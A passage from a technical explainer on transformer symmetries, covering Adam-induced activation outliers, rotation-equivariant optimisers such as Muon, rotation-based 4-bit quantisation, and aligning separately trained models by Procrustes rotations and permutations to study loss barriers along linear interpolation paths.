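A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once with Adam and once with an optimiser that commutes with rotations. For a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum. Both versions reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so the comparison takes a lot of compute for larger models.

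The small size of this model is not a serious weakness for the SGD result, because the argument above predicts a kurtosis of about 3 for a model of any size if the three conditions hold. Outliers under Adam are also common in much larger models, but the test does not show whether Adam alone accounts for the size of those outliers or whether other parts of a large model contribute.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 models. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's update separately) and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model had the worst perplexity, so it may not have learned enough to develop outliers. The smaller experiment rules out this explanation, at least at that scale, because the losses there were equal.

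Kaul and colleagues then changed Adam's coordinates instead of replacing Adam. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices, applies Adam to the result and transforms the step back to the original coordinates. They combined it with a modified softmax that allows an attention head to attend to nothing. Together, the two changes reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance. The modified softmax alone had left the outliers in place, so the change of coordinates probably removed them. This is better evidence than the comparison with SGD because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's fast learning.

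The architecture also has an influence, alongside Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept Adam but removed the normalisation layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down the remaining layers' outputs and limited the attention scores in other ways. With 1.2 billion parameters, the model matched the standard one's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis, by a slightly different measure, rose only to about 20 and was up to four orders of magnitude lower than the standard model's. Simplifying the normalisation without removing it did not help. Of the versions they compared, RMSNorm without any learned parameters had the highest kurtosis.

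RMSNorm without gains treats all directions alike, so it cannot by itself make a large direction lie along an axis. It can still affect how large that direction becomes once the optimiser has favoured an axis. Nobody has fully explained this interaction. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports outliers in standard models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and none in models with a different scaling scheme, but does not identify the mechanism.

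### Optimisers that respect rotations

Until recently, avoiding Adam meant much slower training. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, is a practical alternative. It treats the gradients of a weight matrix as a matrix rather than as a list of separate numbers. Let M be the momentum, the weighted sum of past gradients. Its singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of length 1, and Σ is diagonal. Muon replaces the diagonal entries of Σ with 1 and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate.

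If a read matrix has momentum M = UΣVᵀ, rotating the model changes the momentum to QᵀM = (QᵀU)ΣVᵀ and Muon's update from −ηUVᵀ to −ηQᵀUVᵀ, which is the original update in the new coordinates. The same holds when the rotation multiplies the matrix on the other side. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplications, which also commute with rotations. For a gradient with a single row, such as (3, 4), Muon divides the row by its length and gets (0.6, 0.8).

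ARO, the optimiser of Gong and colleagues, takes another route. It changes the weights by

−η R f(RᵀG)

where G is the gradient and R is a rotation that ARO chooses afresh at each step. The function f may depend on the coordinates, as Adam's rescaling does. But if R turns with the gradient, then RᵀG stays the same and the whole update turns with the model. Gong and colleagues measured training 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as with Muon, in models that use up to 8 billion parameters per token.

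Some axes in a transformer, however, have a fixed meaning. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token, so rotating tokens into one another makes no sense, whereas the columns are coordinates of the residual stream. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) therefore choose a different update for each kind of matrix. For the embedding, one of their options divides each token's row of the gradient by its length, which commutes with reordering the tokens and with rotating the stream. For the output layer, they also remove the part of the update that raises or lowers all next-token scores equally, since it doesn't change the softmax output.

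Lau and Su tested these updates on four kinds of language model, including versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. Using them instead of AdamW for the embedding and output matrices lowered the final validation loss in all four, modestly for Qwen3 and more for Gemma. Lau and Su do not claim that such optimisers always beat Adam, and their results concern loss and stability, not outliers.

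### Muon as people use it

Most models trained with Muon still use Adam for some of their weights. Typically, Muon updates the matrices inside the blocks and Adam updates the embeddings and biases (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Most RMSNorm models also keep a separate gain for every coordinate, which breaks the rotation symmetry regardless of the optimiser.

This common arrangement leaves the preferred coordinates almost intact. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one ingredient at a time:

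| Optimiser | Gains | Extra embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | one per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, also on embeddings | one per coordinate | no | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | one per coordinate | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | one per layer | no | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | one per layer | yes | 0.04 |

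Switching from Adam to the usual form of Muon, which leaves the embeddings to Adam, reduced excess kurtosis by only 13 per cent. Training the embeddings with Muon as well reduced it much further, to 361, but that is still far from 0. The most obvious remaining cause is the separate gain for each coordinate. With one gain per layer, excess kurtosis fell to 67 even though Adam still trained the embeddings.

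The extra matrices, one after the embedding and one before the output layer, start out orthogonal and are trained with the model. They separate the coordinates in which Adam updates the embedding from those of the stream, much like the rotations that Elhage and colleagues inserted. After training, one can multiply them into the embedding and output matrices, which leaves a standard architecture. Combining them with single gains practically eliminated the outliers, which were still absent when Park and colleagues trained such a model on a trillion tokens.

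This also explains why a rotation-invariant normalisation failed to remove the outliers in the earlier experiments, since Adam still favoured the axes. All sources of coordinate preference have to be removed together. By this reasoning, using Muon on all matrices and a single gain per normalisation layer should be enough without the extra matrices, but Park and colleagues did not test that combination, and they tested only one model size.

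Switching to Muon after training is less promising. An optimiser that commutes with rotations does not introduce preferred coordinates, but it does not tend to remove those already in the weights. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with Muon instead of Adam lowered the kurtosis of the activations on only four of eight benchmarks, and describes the differences as small.

### Rotating the outliers away

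Outliers are a practical problem for quantisation, which stores numbers with few bits to save memory and computation. With 4 bits, a simple method divides all entries of a vector by a common step and rounds them to whole numbers from −7 to 7. For the vector (21, 1, −1, 1), the step has to be 3 for the largest entry to fit. The other entries then round to zero, and multiplying by the step again gives (21, 0, 0, 0).

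A rotation can spread the large entry over all coordinates. Multiplying the vector by

½ ·
| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

gives (11, 9, 11, 11). The step is now 11/7, and rounding gives (11, 9.43, 11, 11). Turned back, this is about (21.2, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8). The small entries have survived, and the length of the error has fallen from 1.73 to 0.43.

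*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole language models. It absorbs the gains, then rotates the residual stream by a large matrix of the same kind, a Hadamard matrix with randomly chosen signs. The rotation adds no computation when the model runs, because it is already multiplied into the weights. It would be of little use if the stream had no privileged basis, since it would then only replace one random set of axes with another.

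The vectors inside the layers are harder to rotate. Most of the rotation of an attention head's values can be built into W_V and W_O, which adds no computation when the model runs. Rotary position encoding is applied after the query and key matrices but before the scores are computed, so QuaRot rotates queries and keys at run time, after the encoding. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer also need a rotation at run time, between the activation function and W₂. The method can then store weights, activations and the cached keys and values in 4 bits. In Llama 2 70B, this raised perplexity by at most 0.47 points and preserved 99 per cent of the model's accuracy on standard tests. The model processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast and needed up to 3.89 times less memory while generating text.

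Later methods learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *KurTail*, look for rotations that minimise the kurtosis of the activations. SpinQuant also learns its rotations. Park and colleagues compared it with QuaRot, both on a model trained with Adam and on their outlier-free model. These are the perplexities after 4-bit quantisation:

| Method | Trained with Adam | Outlier-free model |
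|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

Rotating an Adam-trained model after training recovers nearly all of the performance lost to simple rounding. Preventing the outliers works better, though a model without them also benefits from rotation. Outliers also remain a difficulty when training itself uses low precision. *TetraJet-v2*, a recent method for 4-bit training, treats them as one of two main obstacles and handles them separately.

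Smaller outliers do not always make a model easier to quantise. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) used different optimisers to train models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to the same validation loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits without rotating them. At 1.5 billion parameters, the rounded models averaged 62.5 per cent accuracy on three tests with AdamW, 63.9 with Shampoo and 47.8 with Muon. Yet among the optimisers compared in detail at 760 million parameters, Muon had the smallest outliers and Shampoo the largest, measured by the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median.

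Neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after quantisation. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors growing or shrinking as they pass through later layers, which a measurement at one layer misses. The large outliers under Shampoo are also a reason not to infer too much from an optimiser's symmetry. Shampoo's update rule for a single matrix commutes with rotations, but a complete model also has gains and embeddings, which can reintroduce preferred coordinates.

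## How to find the rotation that aligns two models

Suppose two transformers have the same architecture but started training from different random weights. Before averaging or comparing their weights, we have to align them by choosing the equivalent version of one model that is closest to the other.

After absorbing the gains, Theus and colleagues keep model 1 fixed and look for three kinds of change that align model 2 with it: one rotation Q of the whole residual stream, a reordering of the heads in each attention layer, and a reordering of the hidden units in each feed-forward layer.

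### The best rotation in closed form

Stack all the weights of model 1 that touch the stream into a matrix R₁ with d columns, and build R₂ from model 2 in the same way. The rows of the embedding and of the write matrices already have length d. The read matrices go in transposed, because rotating the model changes W_in to QᵀW_in and therefore W_inᵀ to W_inᵀQ. Rotating model 2 then changes R₂ to R₂Q, and we want the orthogonal Q that minimises

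‖R₁ − R₂Q‖²

This is the Procrustes problem, named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to fit them to a bed. Since Q preserves lengths, the expression expands to

‖R₁‖² + ‖R₂‖² − 2 tr(QᵀR₂ᵀR₁)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. Let R₂ᵀR₁ = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so

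tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The singular values are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when every zᵢᵢ is 1, which means Z = I and

Q = UVᵀ

For example, let R₂ have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and let R₁ have the rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3). Then R₂ᵀR₁ has the rows (30, 40) and (−20, 15), which are 50 · (0.6, 0.8) and 25 · (−0.8, 0.6). So U is the identity, the singular values are 50 and 25, and Q has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

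| | First row | Second row | Squared distance from model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (6, 8) | (−4, 3) | 0 |
| Model 2 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 85 |
| Model 2, rotated | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 25 |

The second row now fits exactly. The first row points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be, and no rotation can correct that. Li and Shen also fit a common scale for the stream. In this example the best factor is 1.5. It halves the remaining distance to 12.5 by making the first row fit better and the second worse.

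### Comparing weights or activations

Matching the weights requires no data, but row i of R₁ must correspond to row i of R₂. The rows of the embedding correspond if the models share a vocabulary, because each row belongs to a particular token. The rows of the feed-forward matrices do not, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary.

Using activations avoids this difficulty. If we run the same text through both models and record the stream at some depth, we get two matrices H₁ and H₂ with one row per token, so their rows already correspond. The best rotation is again UVᵀ, now from the singular value decomposition of H₂ᵀH₁. It depends on the chosen text and depth, and it fits best in the directions where that text produces the largest activations.

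One can even fit a rotation between models that share no tokens, as long as their texts correspond. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) did this for separately trained models of different languages. Looking up the nearest vector in the other model found the right counterpart 0.2 per cent of the time without a rotation and 88.7 per cent of the time with one Procrustes rotation per pair. An affine map, which may also stretch and shift the vectors, had a lower mean squared error (0.439 against 0.689) but retrieved fewer counterparts. The paper's explanation is that a rotation preserves every angle, while a freer map reduces the error by stretching some directions more than others.

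### Pairing neurons and heads

To pair the hidden units of a layer, we rotate model 2 and give each pair of units a score: the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Each unit of model 1 then needs a different partner in model 2, and the total score should be as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem. Giving each unit in turn its best available partner can fail, as these scores show:

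| | Unit 1 of model 2 | Unit 2 of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of model 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Unit 2 of model 1 | 7 | 1 |

Taking the 9 first leaves only the 1, for a total of 10, while the other pairing totals 15. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of n units in a number of steps that grows only as the cube of n.

Theus and colleagues match heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O rather than the separate matrices, since only the products affect a head's output. They score each pair of heads by the squared difference between their products, again after rotating model 2, and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the lowest total. Once the heads are paired, Li and Shen solve for the invertible matrices inside each head separately.

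The scores depend on Q, because they compare weights in the coordinates of the stream. Q also depends on the pairing, because the rows of R₁ and R₂ have to correspond. So one solves for Q with the pairings fixed, then for the pairings with Q fixed, and repeats. With Q fixed, each feed-forward layer in a transformer is an ordinary assignment problem, because every layer reads from and writes to the same stream. Theus and colleagues call the feed-forward problem NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known, but this is true of the plain networks in *Git Re-Basin*, where reordering one layer changes the input of the next. In a transformer, the hard part is finding Q and the pairings together, and alternating can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one.

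For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the alternation converged after five rounds. When Theus and colleagues allowed only permutations of the stream instead of rotations, repeating the steps brought no significant improvement.

### Partners with opposite signs

If the gains stay in place, the residual stream of an RMSNorm model allows only signed permutations, and finding the right one is another assignment problem. The usual approach is to run the same text through both models, correlate each coordinate of model 1 with each coordinate of model 2, and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation.

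John Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* shows that choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation fails when signs differ. Suppose model 1 has three uncorrelated coordinates, and model 2 has the same three in the same order but with the signs of the last two flipped. The true partners have correlations of 1, −1 and −1, and all other pairs have 0, so the true pairing has a total of −1. Swapping the last two partners raises the total to 1, so the algorithm chooses the wrong pairing. Using more text doesn't help, because a true partner with the opposite sign still has the lowest possible correlation. In general, when the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two signs are negative, the algorithm finds all partners with the same sign and none with the opposite sign. With random signs, it finds about half of the partners.

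The solution is to match coordinates by maximising the sum of their absolute correlations, then take each sign from the correlation of the matched pair. Sweeney tested both methods on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after applying a random signed permutation to their coordinates. Raw correlation recovered between 49.4 and 49.9 per cent of the pairs, while absolute correlation recovered all of them with the right signs.

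In these tests an exact answer exists, and finding it takes very little text; 22 tokens were enough for TinyLlama. Matching models that differ through training takes far more text. Sweeney matched Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version trained further on mathematics, using samples of different sizes. The matching from 39 tokens agreed with the matching from 36,010 tokens on only 5.7 per cent of the coordinates, and even the matching from 27,044 tokens agreed with it on 93.6 per cent.

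The algorithm also returns a pairing when none exists. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded, about half of the fitted signs were still negative. Finding that half the signs are negative is therefore not evidence of real sign flips. Procrustes needs no special treatment of signs because the orthogonal matrices include reflections.

### Learning the alignment from the loss

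Weight matching treats every weight as equally important, although a small mismatch in some weights can do more damage than a large one in others. Theus and colleagues therefore use its result only as a starting point for a second method, learned matching. It aims to make the models between model 1 and model 2, whose weights are mixtures of theirs, perform well. Let θ₁ be the weights of model 1. The method keeps one freely adjustable matrix for each rotation or permutation and repeats four steps:

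1. Replace each free matrix by the nearest valid transformation. For the stream, this is UVᵀ from the free matrix's singular value decomposition. For heads and hidden units, the Hungarian algorithm finds the nearest permutation.
2. Apply these transformations to model 2, which gives the weights θ₂′.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0.4 and 0.6 and form the mixed weights λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂′.
4. Compute the loss of the mixed model on a batch of data, and use Adam to adjust the free matrices.

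Model 2 computes the same function throughout, because the only thing that changes is which of its equivalent versions is used. A permutation can't change gradually, so for permutations the gradient is computed as if step 1 did no rounding.

Fixing λ at 0.5 left a high loss on either side of the midpoint, while drawing it from the whole range between 0 and 1 raised the loss near the midpoint. The starting point matters more than the range of λ. In vision transformers, learned matching that started from weight matching removed the loss barrier (the rise in loss between the two models) within one or two passes through the data. Without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes.

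The permutations found by weight matching hardly changed during learning, so nearly all the improvement came from the rotation. Li and Shen likewise found that learning the permutations changed none of the assignments. They keep the permutations fixed and learn the rotation, the scale of the stream and the matrices inside the heads.

They also replaced the projection in step 1, which made training unstable in their experiments. They write the rotation in the form that Grishina and colleagues used to save storage:

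Q = (I + K)(I − K)⁻¹, where Kᵀ = −K

This is the Cayley transform. Every such K gives an orthogonal matrix, so Li and Shen can adjust K freely without projecting anything. In two dimensions, K has the rows (0, k) and (−k, 0), and Q is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is k. With k = 1, this is a quarter turn, but a half turn would require an infinite k. In general, the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with the eigenvalue −1, which excludes all those with determinant −1, including reflections. Weight matching may well return one of these, so they multiply the Cayley transform by a fixed matrix of signs chosen at the start. Another option is to apply the result of weight matching to the model's weights first, so that learning starts from K = 0 and Q = I.

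### Moving both models

Li and Shen's main change is to transform both models instead of only one. Let G₁ and G₂ be the rotations of the two streams, and define R = G₂G₁ᵀ, which is also a rotation. The mixed model's read matrices are then

λG₁ᵀW_in¹ + (1 − λ)G₂ᵀW_in² = G₁ᵀ(λW_in¹ + (1 − λ)RᵀW_in²)

where the superscripts number the models, and its write matrices are

λW_out¹G₁ + (1 − λ)W_out²G₂ = (λW_out¹ + (1 − λ)W_out²R)G₁

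The brackets contain the weights obtained by mixing model 1, unrotated, with model 2 rotated by R. The remaining factor G₁ rotates the mixed model's whole residual stream, which doesn't change the model's function. So every two-sided alignment has a one-sided counterpart with the same loss at every λ. Li and Shen prove the same for permutations and for the matrices inside heads.

Transforming both models nevertheless worked better. For the image classifier ViT-Base, the loss barrier fell from 1.05 to 0.82, and for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, from 0.27 to 0.18. Since the set of possible mixed models is the same either way, the gain must come from easier optimisation. Li and Shen suggest that the two models can move towards a smoother region together, and that two simple transformations are easier to learn than one complicated one. For example, the Cayley transform cannot produce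 a half turn from one K, but it can rotate each model a quarter turn in opposite directions, which has the same relative effect.

When they transformed only one model, applying the weight-matching result to its weights beforehand lowered the barrier from 1.47 to 1.05 for ViT-Base and from 0.41 to 0.27 for Pythia-160M. This step adds no freedom either and only changes the starting point for learning K, so the improvement also points to optimisation.

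### What the fitted rotation looks like

If two separately trained models differed mostly by a reordering of their coordinates, rotations would add little to the older methods. Eigenvalues are one way to study a fitted rotation. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each corresponds to an angle on the unit circle. For the identity matrix, all the angles are zero, while for a large random rotation they are spread evenly around the circle.

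Theus and colleagues found that the angles of the weight-matching rotation were spread nearly evenly, and concluded that the rotation is largely arbitrary. Learned matching then refined this rotation rather than finding a different one, because most of the angles in its correction were within 45 degrees of zero.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between the activations of nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. The angles of these rotations were statistically indistinguishable from those of uniformly random rotations. Their distance from the identity matrix, ‖Q − I‖, was within 0.1 per cent of √(2d) = 32, the value expected for a random rotation of the model's residual stream, which has d = 512 dimensions. McCann concluded that the coordinates of separately trained models differ by "an essentially uniform random rotation".

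A random permutation would pass both tests. The squared distance from the identity is 2d − 2 tr(Q), so a distance close to 32 only means that the trace is small. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of coordinates it leaves in place, which averages 1 for a random permutation. A trace of 1 gives a distance of √1022 ≈ 31.97, also within 0.1 per cent of 32.

The angles do not separate the two cases either. *The distribution of eigenvalues of randomized permutation matrices* (2010) notes that the eigenvalues of a permutation matrix depend only on its cycles, which are groups of coordinates that replace one another in a circle. Each cycle spaces its angles evenly, so a cycle of four coordinates has angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average, with most of the coordinates in the longest few. In any arc starting at zero,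 each cycle contributes at most one angle more or less than an even spread would, so the total deviation is at most about 7 in 512, or 1.4 per cent. The test McCann used would need a deviation of about 6 per cent to reject an even spread for a single matrix of this size.

Even two models with nothing in common could give such a spectrum. If R₁ and R₂ contained independent Gaussian numbers, every rotation would be equally likely to be the best fit. McCann's rotations do reflect something the models share, because a tool trained to reconstruct one model's activations works on another model's only after the rotation. But the spectrum alone isn't enough to distinguish a dense rotation from a permutation or from noise.

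Sweeney proposes a sharper test, which measures how close Q is to the nearest signed permutation. Choose one entry from each row and column of Q so that the sum of their absolute values is as large as possible (a linear assignment problem again), and divide the sum by d:

ρ(Q) = (1/d) max Σ |q_{π(j),j}|

The maximum is over all permutations π. ρ is 1 if Q is a signed permutation and less than 1 otherwise. For the 45-degree rotation in two dimensions, ρ is 0.71. All entries of a large random rotation matrix are small, so ρ is close to zero.

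Sweeney applied this measure to models with 1,536 residual stream dimensions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the rotation between them has ρ = 0.966, so it is almost a signed permutation. It is in fact almost the identity, because further training left the coordinates where they were. The rotation between the same DeepSeek model and Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run, has ρ = 0.110, barely above the chance level of 0.088. A signed permutation therefore explains almost none of this rotation.

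A prediction test on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B supports this. On text not used for fitting, the best signed permutation predicted one model's activations from the other's worse than guessing the average would (R² = −0.72). A rotation reached R² = 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map reached 0.47. Mixing coordinates therefore helps, but the rotation still leaves most of the variance in the activations unexplained.

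Some individual coordinates correspond between models. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that 28 of the 896 coordinates had the same partner and sign on three kinds of text. For 24 of these, the largest entry in the fitted rotation gave the same partner and sign. A few shared coordinates are plausible if Adam favours the axes in both models, though they make up only 3 per cent of the residual stream.

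The two Qwen generations are a harder case than McCann's nine copies or the pairs that Theus and colleagues aligned, because they differ in more than their random seeds. A low ρ between them doesn't rule out a higher ρ between models trained on the same data. Measuring ρ for such pairs would require only the fitted rotation and one run of the Hungarian algorithm.

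## Straight low-loss paths between separately trained transformers

One way to test an alignment is to mix the two models' weights. Let θ₁ be the weights of model 1 and θ₂ the weights of the chosen equivalent version of model 2. For every λ between 0 and 1, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ is another model, and these mixtures form a straight line between the two. The loss L usually rises along the way, often so much that the models in the middle are useless. The loss barrier is the largest excess over the loss one would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other:

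B(θ₁, θ₂) = max [L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λL(θ₁) − (1 − λ)L(θ₂)], over all λ from 0 to 1

Two models with similar losses are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. A barrier can't be negative, because the expression in brackets is zero at both ends. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a barrier of 0.41 for a language model means that perplexity at the worst point is about 1.5 times the expected value, and a barrier of 4.35 means that it is about 77 times the expected value.

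Even two models that compute the same function can have a loss barrier between them. In the small ReLU network from the first section, one hidden unit receives x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. The swapped version has them in the opposite order. Averaging the two sets of weights cancels x₂, so both units receive x₁ and the averaged network ignores its second input. It returns 7 instead of 6 for the input (1, 2), and 0 instead of 5 for (0, −1). The mean squared error on these two inputs is therefore 13 for the averaged network, compared with 0 for the two original networks.

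John Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* measures the same effect in a real language model. Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to TinyLlama's residual stream, which left the model's function unchanged, and found a barrier of 6.36 between the original and transformed models. Undoing only the permutation left a barrier of 6.47, while undoing the sign changes as well removed the barrier.

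### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that mismatched hidden units explain nearly all barriers between separately trained networks. In Ainsworth and colleagues' informal restatement, one can reorder the units of most solutions that SGD finds so that no barrier remains on the straight line between them. The loss landscape seems to contain countless separate basins, regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss. If the conjecture is right, most of the basins that training reaches are reordered copies of a single one.

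The early support, reviewed in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024), came from small networks. Entezari and colleagues found permutations that brought the barrier close to zero for wide fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits. *Git Re-Basin* did the same for widened ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but ResNets of ordinary width kept a much larger barrier.

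Width seems to matter because a wide layer offers more candidates for each match, but increasing the width doesn't always lower the barrier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed network. As the width increases, the barrier after the best permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

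Verma and Elbayad tested permutations on five BERT models that differed in their random initial weights and in the order of their training data. For each of the ten pairs, they matched the coordinates whose activations correlated best. They used one permutation for the whole residual stream and one for the hidden units of each feed-forward layer. In each attention layer, they reordered the heads and the coordinates within each head. The barriers were consistently lower than with averaging the weights without permuting them, but they did not disappear.

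BERT normalises after each block and keeps its gains, so its architecture doesn't allow general rotations of the residual stream. The avoidable part of the remaining barrier is therefore more likely to come from the attention heads than from the missing rotations. Verma and Elbayad only reordered the coordinates inside each head, whereas BERT's heads allow any invertible matrix there. Some of the barrier may also reflect real differences between the models.

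### Rotations in small transformers

Theus and colleagues isolated the effect of rotating the residual stream. They trained vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10 and on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The models had six layers, eight heads and a 256-dimensional stream, and they trained for 150 epochs with Adam from four random seeds. The researchers also trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch on BookCorpus, a collection of books. These had six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. All barriers are for test data:

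| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, permutations only | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Activation matching, Verma and Elbayad's method, removed only a small part of the barrier in GPT-2. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because both alignments are learned from the same loss and differ only in which transformations of the residual stream they allow. Allowing rotations removed the barrier for the vision models and about three quarters of the remaining barrier for GPT-2.

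Weight matching uses no data, but with a rotation it did about as well on GPT-2 as learned matching with permutations, and slightly better on CIFAR-10. This is further evidence that the advantage of rotations doesn't come only from giving a learning procedure more numbers to adjust. GPT-2's remaining barrier of 0.41 is substantial, and it was measured on a single pair of models.

Sweeney aligned two separately trained RMSNorm models without absorbing the gains. The models had 10 million parameters, four layers and a 256-dimensional stream, and were trained for 1,000 steps on WikiText from different seeds. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.68. The best permutation lowered it to 0.66, and the best signed permutation to 0.42, so allowing sign flips removed more than a third of the barrier that remained after permutation. We can't tell from this result how much further a general rotation would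 have lowered the barrier.

Theus and colleagues also joined vision transformers with residual streams of different widths, 256 and 512 dimensions. Padding the smaller model's stream with zeros turns the vector (3, 4), for example, into (3, 4, 0, 0). This lowers the root mean square from 3.54 to 2.5, which makes RMSNorm's output √2 times as large, so the read weights have to be divided by √2. The padded stream can then be rotated to match the larger model's.

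This worked only in part, because the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model with both weight matching and learned matching. Theus and colleagues describe the path as having zero loss barrier once the mixture leans towards the larger model. But the barrier is defined using the maximum over the whole line, so there is still a barrier.

Another experiment replaced the permutations of heads and hidden units with "soft" permutations, which can match one unit to a weighted mixture of several others. This often improved the models near the midpoint of the line. However, the aligned version of model 2 generally no longer computed the same function as the original, so the line may not end at a model equivalent to model 2.

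### Pretrained models

Theus and colleagues aligned small models trained on the same data, whereas Li and Shen used pairs of public pretrained models. The Pythia language models, from the research group EleutherAI, come in two versions per size. One was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the Pile without duplicate documents. The paired vision transformers, in small and base sizes, also differ in their training data. One was trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet-1k, and the other on ImageNet-1k alone.

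Li and Shen subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead of interpolating between them, which makes little difference when the ends are about equally good. They measured these barriers:

| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Two-sided matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
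| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching worked well on the small models of Theus and colleagues, but it barely helped on the models in this table, and it raised the barrier for the two largest Pythia models. Li and Shen suggest that small misalignments add up over many layers. The figures for the vision models may hide partial progress, though. Without alignment, the models midway along the path classify about 0.1 per cent of images correctly, which is chance for 1,000 classes, and an alignment can improve a good deal before such a model does better than guessing.

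Learning the alignment from the loss lowered the barrier substantially, and transforming both models lowered it further. The barrier stayed low for larger Pythia models, at 0.19 for 1.4 billion parameters and 0.18 for 6.9 billion. It was higher, at 0.55, for two 1.8-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. For OLMo-7B and its "Twin" model, it was 1.53. These two OLMo models have perplexities of 10.83 and 11.61, but perplexity reached 51.80 at the midpoint between them. Li and Shen conclude that size alone doesn't determine how easily models can be connected, and they name training data, initialisation and the course of training as possible factors.

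Accuracy can also drop noticeably along a path with a low loss barrier. On ImageNet, the two ViT-Large models have accuracies of 85.8 and 83.0 per cent. After two-sided matching, the worst model on the line between them reaches 69.4 per cent, which is far better than guessing but too low for it to replace either original.

Li and Shen also removed parts of the alignment to see which ones mattered:

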